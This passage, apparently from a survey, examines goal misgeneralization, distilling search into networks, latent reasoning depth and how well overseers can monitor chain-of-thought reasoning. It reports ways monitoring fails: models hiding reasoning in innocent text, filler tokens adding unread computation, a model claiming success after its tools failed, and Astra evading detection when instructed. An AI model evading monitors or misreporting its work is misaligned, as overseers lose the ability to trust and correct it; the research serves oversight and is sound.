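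Ordinary training can tolerate the wrong goal when few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. If each level's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, a policy that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops once a policy is within ε of the best average return can therefore accept the proxy policy whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, a proxy policy that fails on all of them loses only 0.01 on average. If they make up 90% of the levels the agent meets after deployment, its average loss rises to 0.9.

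Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against regret instead, which for a policy π on a level θ is

G(π;θ) = max V(π′;θ) − V(π;θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese far from the corner.

In theory, minimizing the maximum regret removes the problem. A policy that is optimal on every level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after deployment. The proof assumes that the adversary can reach the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them.

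In the experiments, the regret-based methods usually resisted goal misgeneralization with a smaller share of distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed. The best of them, which could edit levels and had access to the highest possible return for each, did so in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

Without that knowledge, a program has to estimate the highest possible return on a level from the best result agents have achieved there. This failed in keys and chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely achieved a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the highest possible return on those levels, and therefore the agents' regret.

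### Retargeting the search

If a network contains a search with a separate goal, changing the goal might not require new training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes to "retarget the search". Researchers would locate the network's general-purpose internal search and a concept that would make a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then set the search's target to that concept. This assumes that the network has developed both the search and the concept.

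A follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), explains that a search is retargetable if it accepts goals from a fairly wide class as input. The maze planner is retargetable because it takes the cheese's position as an input.

Wentworth argues that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system learns a goal different from the one it was trained on. Retargeting doesn't settle which target to choose, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

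Rohin Shah objected in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that networks will probably not contain such a search, because training favours heuristics that need less computation. A network might generate ten plans and pick the best, but most of the work would be in generating those ten. If a network has learned to propose ten ways to win a chess game, changing the criterion for the final choice to "lose as quickly as possible" would only make it pick the worst of ten attempts to win.

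Even a real search may depend on heuristics that suit only one goal. Another commenter imagined retargeting Stockfish to maximize the number of pawns it ever has. Its evaluation function and tables of solved endgames would be useless, and building replacements would probably require a separate learning process. AlphaZero's policy and value network would have the same problem. Changing the goal of the remaining search therefore achieves less as a developer distils more of the search into a network.

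Wentworth replied that a program can generate some heuristics automatically for any goal. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of how far away any target is. Wentworth also expects general-purpose systems to call their search repeatedly on smaller problems, so researchers would only need to retarget the outermost call. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure, but still expected most systems to rely on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

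Experiments on small agents give partial support to both sides. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which was trained with the cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner diverged, the agent went to the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it often did not pursue its proxy goal of reaching the corner. Three measures of distance, such as how near the cheese was to the point where the routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails.

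Halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%.

The researchers then raised a single activation out of 32,768, at the point in one channel that corresponded to a chosen square. The agent often went toward that square and ignored the real cheese. The method worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner. It was less effective than moving the cheese, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese's location. Subtracting the activations associated with the cheese made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding them had no effect.

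This is good evidence that a policy can contain something that works like an adjustable target, even when its developers never gave it one. But the target was a position on the map, which is much simpler than a user's intentions. Mini and colleagues also did not show that the network searches for a route. It may instead have learned a set of responses to cheese, which they redirected.

A later experiment found no adjustable target. *Searching for Goals* (2025) examined an agent with five million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes predicted the agent's likely subgoals equally well from its activations and from the raw game state, so they gave no evidence of a stored goal. Changing the activations along the directions the probes had learned did not redirect the agent.

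The researcher did get the agent to perform new tasks by changing its weights. He or she retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as killing cows, then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained agent on its new task. *Searching for Goals* interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, which the agent had already acquired in training, and finds no sign of long-term planning that could serve an arbitrary new goal. The Sokoban agents do plan, but their game has no other goal to give them, so experiments on them can't show whether researchers could retarget a learned planner.

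## Language models that answer without written reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write out a chain of thought before the answer. Shortening this reasoning or switching it off makes answers faster and cheaper, much as switching off search does for a chess program. Without written reasoning, the model has to reach its answer with what its layers can compute directly.

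### What carries over from search

Written reasoning is a form of deliberation at deployment. A model choosing a meeting date may write down Tuesday, then write that Tuesday is a public holiday and try Wednesday instead. Each token becomes input for the next ones, so a longer text allows a longer chain of calculation, much as more simulations allow a deeper search tree. Developers can distil the results of this reasoning into a network that answers without writing it out.

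However, written reasoning is rarely a tree search with a value function. A reasoning model usually writes a single text, and unlike in MCTS, no separate program lists the alternatives or compares their scores, so the mathematical guarantees for lookahead don't apply. Written reasoning is also a weaker record for an overseer than an engine's visit counts, because the visit counts determine the engine's move, while the network that writes the answer may rely on its reasoning heavily or hardly at all.

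Some language models have a value function during training. In PPO, the method that trained the CoinRun agents, a critic uses a partly written text to estimate how much reward the finished text will earn. Developers usually discard the critic after training because the model can write without it. If they kept it, they could use a one-step value lookup to compare several possible continuations, but evaluating each one would take extra computation.

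### Training a model to skip the written steps

The simplest way to distil reasoning is to run a model with extra steps, keep only its answers, and train it to give those answers directly. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with several prompting methods, including one in which the model rephrases a question before answering it. System 2 and System 1 are the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. For several methods, the distilled model did better than the original did without the extra steps, and it used less computation than the full method. But The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* reports that the approach did not work for chain of thought.

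An earlier method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, copied a teacher's activations instead of its answers. The 2023 paper trained one network to predict, from the question alone, the activations that a teacher would have while writing out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found that a simpler method worked better. They first trained a model to write out its working, then removed the working a few tokens at a time while training continued. If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the working and y is the answer, then the loss after removing s tokens is

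L = −log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. The model first learns to write all of this. Training then gradually removes tokens from the working until none are left and the model has to write 408 immediately. Removing tokens too fast spoiled the result, so the schedule removed about eight per pass through the training data. The training program occasionally removed a few extra tokens to prepare the model for the next stage.

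| Model and task | Writes its working | Trained on answers only | Working removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4-digit multiplication | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, school word problems | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school word problems | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, school word problems | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Training a language model only on answers corresponds to training a chess network on best moves. A model trained this way failed completely on 9-digit multiplication, but the same network learned the task almost perfectly when the written working was removed step by step during training. It also ran 11 times faster than the version that wrote out about 246 tokens of working. Writing the answer probably helped, because the model wrote it one digit at a time, starting with the units, and could use each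 digit to work out the next.

The results were less impressive on word problems, which vary more than multiplication. Phi-3 scored only three percentage points higher than it did when trained on answers alone. Even in multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps for 11-digit numbers without writing some of them out. A version that wrote out some of the steps was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote out all of them.

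Training on long reasoning may also improve direct answers without any special procedure. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that reasoning models can solve hard problems with little more computation than a direct answer takes, while ordinary models perform much worse when they have to rely on their own reasoning.

Developers can also shorten reasoning by penalizing its length. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every 1,000 tokens of reasoning subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A model that writes 6,000 tokens and is right 99% of the time averages 0.39, while one that writes 1,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time averages 0.85. Reinforcement learning would favour the shorter reasoning even though it leads to more wrong answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists such penalties among the reasons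 why written reasoning may become less useful to overseers.

### Reasoning effort in deployed models

Operators of many deployed models can set the level of reasoning effort, which plays a role similar to the number of simulations in MCTS. This setting does not always determine how much the model writes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems in use, Anthropic's models adjust their reasoning to each request, so a customer cannot predict exactly when a model will reason.

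Customers may not see the reasoning that a model writes. In May 2026, OpenAI gave them a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic could supply the full text, a summary or nothing, and supplied nothing by default for some models. A developer can therefore monitor reasoning that its customers never see, while an outside overseer may have little more than the answer, even when the model reasoned at length.

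### How much models can do without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff described Think Fast, a study of what models can do when they must answer without writing any reasoning first. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to prevent written reasoning.

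For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a question that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as t increases. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.5, h was about three minutes.

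The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The testing organisation METR had found that the horizon doubled every 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. Ward and colleagues note that the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning.

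The human times are the most obvious weak point. Some were measured, but for many questions the researchers used estimates from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The trend was roughly the same when they included only questions with measured times. As a further check, they replaced human time with the smallest number of reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

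Minutes of human work are also an uneven measure of reasoning. A model may have memorized a fact that a person has to work out, and it can compute in parallel many parts of a long multiplication that a person does one at a time. Other problems make the estimate too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so they may do it badly, and a model could in principle hide some reasoning in text that looks innocent.

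Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough to recognise a test or decide whether to follow an instruction, but is probably too little for complex long-term plans to gain power.

### The estimates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Within days, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the Think Fast method to it, using 37 of the question sets. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard questions to show where its success rate drops. The curve for short-answer questions gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite.

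The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks, which would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they left out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

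A reader objected that the fitted curve gave no reason to expect complete failure on long tasks. The researchers replied that the curve is not very informative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles. Astra would plausibly fail a 96-hour task without writing anything down. But the number of imaginary task sets is arbitrary, and it changes the estimated horizon. With tasks starting at two hours, adding one set gives a horizon of 1.1 hours, and adding 20 gives 16 minutes.

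Success also declines gradually with task length rather than stopping at the 50% horizon. On the 19-minute curve, k is about 0.55, so Astra would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half and about 22% of tasks that take three hours.

The scores on individual tasks are firmer evidence of the change since GPT-5.5.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
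|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra received a more forceful instruction to answer immediately than GPT-5.5 did, and had one attempt per question instead of eight. These differences in test conditions seem too small to explain a rise from 28% to 92%. Sudoku and KenKen, which people often solve by trying a number and following its consequences, remained hard.

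Meaningless text also helped Astra. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but the network runs its layers on each one, so it can do more calculations in parallel. An overseer who read the numbers would learn nothing about those calculations.

### Opaque serial depth

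Extra tokens in the prompt let a model do more work in parallel but do not lengthen its longest chain of calculation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring that chain by its opaque serial depth, the largest number of simple operations that a system can perform in sequence between one readable result and the next.

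The depth calculation breaks the network into operations on at most two numbers. Adding n numbers then takes about log₂ n steps, because the program can add pairs at the same time. In a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the first layer takes two steps, a multiplication and the unit's response. The second takes four, because adding four numbers takes two more. The output takes three, for a total depth of nine.

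The shallowest possible version of a large network usually can't be found, so the method gives an upper bound on its depth. For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models analysed, the bound is 4,370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The bound is 4,490 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only eight steps. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is 11,662.

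Other designs behave very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations per token, and C is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable written reasoning | L·(log T + log D) |
| Network that passes activations from token to token | (L + T)·log D |
| Transformer that feeds activations back in place of reasoning text | C·L·(log T + log D) |
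| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit from L, T and D |

If the largest Gemma 3 model fed its activations back into itself 1,000 times, its depth would rise to roughly 12 million. When the model writes out its reasoning, the depth stays at 11,662 however long it reasons, because each token counts as a readable result and restarts the count.

Long lookahead seems to need many steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that, under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of very low depth can solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process. A network can still plan a few moves ahead within its layers, as some game networks do, but longer plans should eventually require written text.

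The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand, it contains no newly invented tokens, and developers have not turned it into a code for some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training starts. But the rule still counts text as readable if later reinforcement learning makes it hard to follow, so low depth does not guarantee that an overseer can understand the reasoning.

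A network's depth limits what it can compute but doesn't determine how much it learns to compute. Deng and colleagues' two versions of GPT-2 Small had the same number of layers, but one solved none of the 9-digit multiplications and the other solved 99%.

### Astra's recurrent depth

A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. The repeated layers use the same weights, so the model gains depth without becoming larger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the depth of a standard transformer as roughly

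L · (4·log₂D + log₂T + 17).

Its definition of a simple operation is broader than Brown-Cohen and colleagues', so the two sets of numbers can't be compared. By this formula, a model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and 131,072 tokens of text has a depth of 5,160. Running every layer twice would raise the depth to 10,320. When Redwood made its comparison, no openly available model with written reasoning exceeded 17,000.

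Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, in which a model loops through the same layers before producing each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra still writes out its reasoning in addition to running these loops.

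Some critics who spoke to Kahn worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard on readable reasoning. This concern is reasonable because looping has no natural limit. A model with two passes is close to an ordinary transformer, but a developer can add more passes without adding weights.

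It is unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's results. If the 15-to-40-minute range is right, Astra's estimated horizon is at least several times GPT-5.5's, a larger change than a doubling of depth. But Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5, and the experiments on multiplication show how much training can change what a network does at a fixed depth. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the decline in Astra's monitorability. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

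### What overseers gain from written reasoning

A monitor is usually another language model that reads a system's output and flags suspicious behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to let the monitor read the system's reasoning as well. On hard tasks, a transformer needs the text as working memory, so at least part of its reasoning appears there. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to.

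The first reason is stronger, because a model cannot leave out text that it needs to complete the task. But it applies to fewer tasks as models can do more computation in their layers, so growth in the no-reasoning horizon matters for oversight. It also does not cover harmful actions that require little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that written reasoning can look harmless while the important computation happens in the activations.

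Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a system's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. They measure it by multiplying the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without the property that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cases with cheating and doesn't flag 95% of cases without it scores 0.855. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores zero.

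Grading the monitor is difficult because the researchers need to know what it should detect. In some tests, they gave the model a coding task that it could pass only by cheating. In others, they chose math problems that people can solve only with certain theorems, then checked whether the monitor could find one of those theorems in the model's reasoning.

They also changed the prompt and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time when the prompt contains a hint that D is right. The hint must account for at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of the D answers given with it. A monitor receives the full detection score if it flags at least that share of those answers.

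Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and monitorability was generally low with very short reasoning or actions alone. At every effort setting, a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and answers. Reading the reasoning worked less well on tasks that the model could not complete because its tools had failed. The model sometimes claimed success anyway, with no sign in its reasoning that it was going to lie, probably because such a lie takes no planning.

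Operators can get better oversight by using more computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model can perform about as well and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The comparison used only one training run for each model size, and the tests of ability were close to what the models had trained on, so the extra computation needed may differ for unfamiliar work.

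Monitoring can also start after the model answers. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This improved detection most at low reasoning effort, where the models had originally written little reasoning. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers. In principle, an operator could use this method on a model that answered without reasoning, though a later explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

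Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that readable reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what happened in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face.

### Whether the reasoning reflects the decision

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. A monitor can work without complete faithfulness, as long as the text contains enough information to predict the behaviour being monitored. But if the model's answer is determined before it writes anything, the text is a poor explanation of that answer.

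Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found signs of such early decisions in four open-weight models. They gave the models harmful and harmless requests. A probe that read the activations at the first reasoning token predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% whether the model would refuse, though the token itself was almost useless for prediction.

The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated eight answers from that point. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, so the rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome. The researchers also compared the models with reasoning switched on and off, and between 70% and 97% of requests got the same decision either way. When the decisions differed, reasoning made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and it made the fourth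 refuse more of both.

An early decision can still be sound, since many requests are plainly harmful or harmless. The result concerns refusals and does not extend to every task. Written steps clearly change the answer in mathematics, where they raised Mistral 7B's score on word problems from 38% to 68%. Reasoning seems to matter most when the model has something to calculate. When the model makes a quick judgement about whether to comply, an overseer may learn as much from the activations as from the text.

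Even incomplete reasoning can include information that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
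| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

An overseer who read only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, while one who read the reasoning would have found it in 88%. Keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 94.7% of cases for one model and 19.6% for another.

Young's keyword search probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer. The 11.8% of cases with no mention are the harder problem for an overseer, because neither the reasoning nor the answer showed any sign of the hint's influence.

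### Astra's monitorability and alignment

OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but better aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that this text is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treated the lack of such control as reassuring. The findings about Astra come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they reflect its abilities more than its usual behaviour.

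In other tests, Astra was better than Sol at respecting security limits and staying within its assigned task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors relied on written reasoning, some of the reduction could come from weaker detection instead of better behaviour. Tests that check a model's actions directly are less affected by this problem. OpenAI says it will keep working to preserve readable reasoning, but concludes that developers also need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on it.

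## Does amortization hide a misgeneralized goal from overseers?

For a game program, the search tree plays a role like that of written reasoning in a language model, because it gives overseers some evidence of why the system acted as it did. The worry that dropping the search could conceal a wrong goal depends on five premises:

1. A running search leaves a record of the futures it considered and the scores it gave them.
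2. Dropping the search removes that record.
3. The distilled network can absorb a proxy goal that fits the teacher's choices in training.
4. The network stays competent enough to pursue the proxy in new situations.
5. Tests that resemble training cannot tell the proxy from the intended goal.

If all five are true, a system could pass its tests and then competently pursue the wrong goal after deployment, with no record of the futures it preferred.

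People draw three different conclusions from this argument and often confuse them. The first is that amortization creates the wrong goal, which the network would not have without distillation. The second is that amortization permanently hides a goal that would have arisen anyway, by removing evidence that overseers cannot get in any other way. The third and weakest is that amortization delays discovery, because the evidence still exists but overseers look at it later or less often. Research so far supports the third conclusion much better than the other two.

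### What a search record contains

A search record can explain a choice that looks odd on its own. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which AlphaZero moved a bishop forward, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. A grandmaster who studied the position moved the bishop straight to that square. AlphaZero's search contained the reason for the detour, which an overseer could hardly have guessed from the first bishop move alone. In one line, White later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only if Black's pawn has advanced and left the king exposed.

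A search tree could expose a wrong goal in the same way. Suppose the agent from the keys and chests task chose its actions by searching with its learned values. Its tree might contain one branch that opens the last chest immediately and another that first fetches a useless key, with a higher score for the second branch. An overseer who compared the two would have good evidence that the agent valued keys for their own sake.

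The search tree could sometimes reveal a misgeneralized goal before the agent met an unusual situation. In Shah and colleagues' game with apples, shields and monsters, a search that looked far enough ahead would reach futures with no monsters left, and overseers could tell from its scores there whether the agent still valued shields. Looking ahead would not help in the maze, because the cheese stays in the corner in every future the search can reach from a training level.

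But nobody can read a whole search tree. AlphaZero searched nearly five million positions per move in its matches, so a program has to reduce the tree to a main line and a few alternatives, and it may leave out the branch that matters. The scores are also opaque. AlphaZero's main line after the bishop move ends in a position scored as slightly better for White, and that score depends on the value network. If the network has learned to value the wrong thing, the tree contains high scores for the wrong futures but no explanation of them. MuZero's tree is even harder to read because it represents future states as blocks of numbers.

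Schut and colleagues found a way to get more out of the tree. They took the line that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines that had lower values or fewer visits in the same search. For each position along these lines, they recorded the network's activations. They then looked for a direction v in the activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t

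at every step t, where z⁺ stands for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ for those on a rejected one. If the activations at some step are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the rejected line, the direction (1, 0) meets the condition because 3 is greater than 1. A direction that meets it throughout may represent something the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

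Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know them, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder for not being distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied 13 of the concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, since the group was small and the exercise may simply have encouraged the players to look for unusual moves.

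An overseer would need to adapt the method, because it is used to find intermediate aims, such as gaining space, and rests on the assumption that AlphaZero's final aim is a good result. Its output is also limited to directions and example positions, with no description in words. It is unknown whether the method would uncover a wrong final goal.

Overseers can get some of this evidence without a search tree. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the concept study, shifted the network's activations along a concept's direction and found that the policy then solved more of the puzzles that call for that concept. Langosco and colleagues learned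 what the CoinRun critic valued using only a set of images. An overseer with access to the value network can score any future they think of, but a search tree also includes futures they would not have thought of.

### Rerunning the search as an audit

A developer who drops the search at deployment can still keep the search program to check the network later. The operator logs the situations the network encountered, runs the search on them, and flags every case where the search picks a different action. This requires a simulator or a good learned model, so it suits chess far better than the work of a language model.

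Rerunning the search shows why the search would choose an action. While the search chose the system's actions, its tree determined them, but the network may choose the same action for a different reason. As long as the cheese is in the corner, a search for cheese and a network that heads for the corner choose the same actions. The audit can detect the difference only in situations where the two goals call for different actions.

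Suppose a fraction q of deployment situations are of this kind, and that the search always makes the intended choice in them while the network always follows the proxy. If the auditor checks n situations at random, the chance of missing every one of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of situations that reveal the goal | Chance that 300 checks miss it | Checks needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
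| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 |

If 300 checks find no sign of a proxy goal, that is fairly good evidence against a proxy that is detectable in 1 of 100 situations, but almost no evidence against one that is detectable in 1 of 10,000. Fairly good evidence takes roughly 3/q checks, where q is the fraction of situations in which the proxy is detectable.

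In chess, the larger audit takes little computing time. Leela took 116 milliseconds for a search of 400 simulations, and at that speed 30,000 searches take just under an hour. Interpreting the results is harder. The smallest ChessBench transformer that learned action values disagreed with Stockfish's best move in 37% of positions. At that rate, 30,000 checks would produce about 11,100 disagreements, of which only about three would come from the wrong goal. An auditor can discard cases where the search gives the two moves almost equal values, but the rest would still include a great many ordinary mistakes. The auditor would have to look for a pattern in the remaining disagreements, such as a preference for one part of the board.

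All of this assumes that the search has the intended goal. If the search makes the same wrong choice as the network in a share s of the revealing situations, the chance of a miss rises to

(1 − q(1 − s))ⁿ.

With q at 1 in 100 and s at 90%, 300 checks miss the problem 74% of the time, compared with 5% when s is 0. With s at 100%, the teacher shares the student's error everywhere, so the audit returns a perfect score no matter how many checks are run. This is a realistic danger when the search scores possible futures with the same learned values, or with the reward model that produced the error.

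A useful audit therefore needs an independent standard, such as a search that can reach the end of the game and apply the real rules. In chess, an operator could check Leela against Stockfish because there are several strong engines with different evaluations, but few other tasks have comparable alternatives.

Even a good audit finds the problem later than a running search could. When a search with the right goal chooses every action, a program can log each difference between the network's first choice and the search's final choice with almost no extra computation. If 1 situation in 10,000 reveals the proxy, the first disagreement that reveals it arrives after about 10,000 decisions on average, and the search overrules the network before the system acts. If the operator drops the search and audits 1% of decisions, the average wait is a million decisions, and by then the system will have acted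 on the proxy about 100 times. Auditing 10% of decisions would cut the wait to 100,000. This comparison assumes that someone would have looked at the logged differences while the search was running.

### Whether distillation creates the proxy

Goal misgeneralization can arise without any search to distil, as it did in CoinRun and the mazes. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for the problem. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They regard both conditions as easy to meet in realistic tasks. Whether the agent learns the proxy then depends on whether the training method favours it, for instance because the proxy is simpler or gives more frequent feedback than the real reward.

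A distilled network can meet these conditions too. If a search for cheese supplies the labels and the cheese is always in the corner, every label also fits the goal of reaching the corner. But distillation removes one reason for a network to learn a proxy, the rarity of the real reward, because the search supplies a label in every state. Labels that cover all the actions may help further, because they can teach the network that an unnecessary detour wastes time, which it might never learn from its own successful play. Distillation from a teacher with the right goal could therefore make a proxy less likely, though this has not been tested.

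The closest evidence on what a network learns from search comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Go and on Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. In some training runs, a tactical module guided the search at its root toward moves that dealt with immediate threats or opportunities. The module gave the network no input, so it could affect the network only through the games and move choices that the search produced. Li and colleagues then tested the programs with the module on or off and measured how often the programs answered threats they had to meet.

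| Training | Test | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | Module off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| With the module | Module off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| With the module | Module on | 100% | 99.6% |

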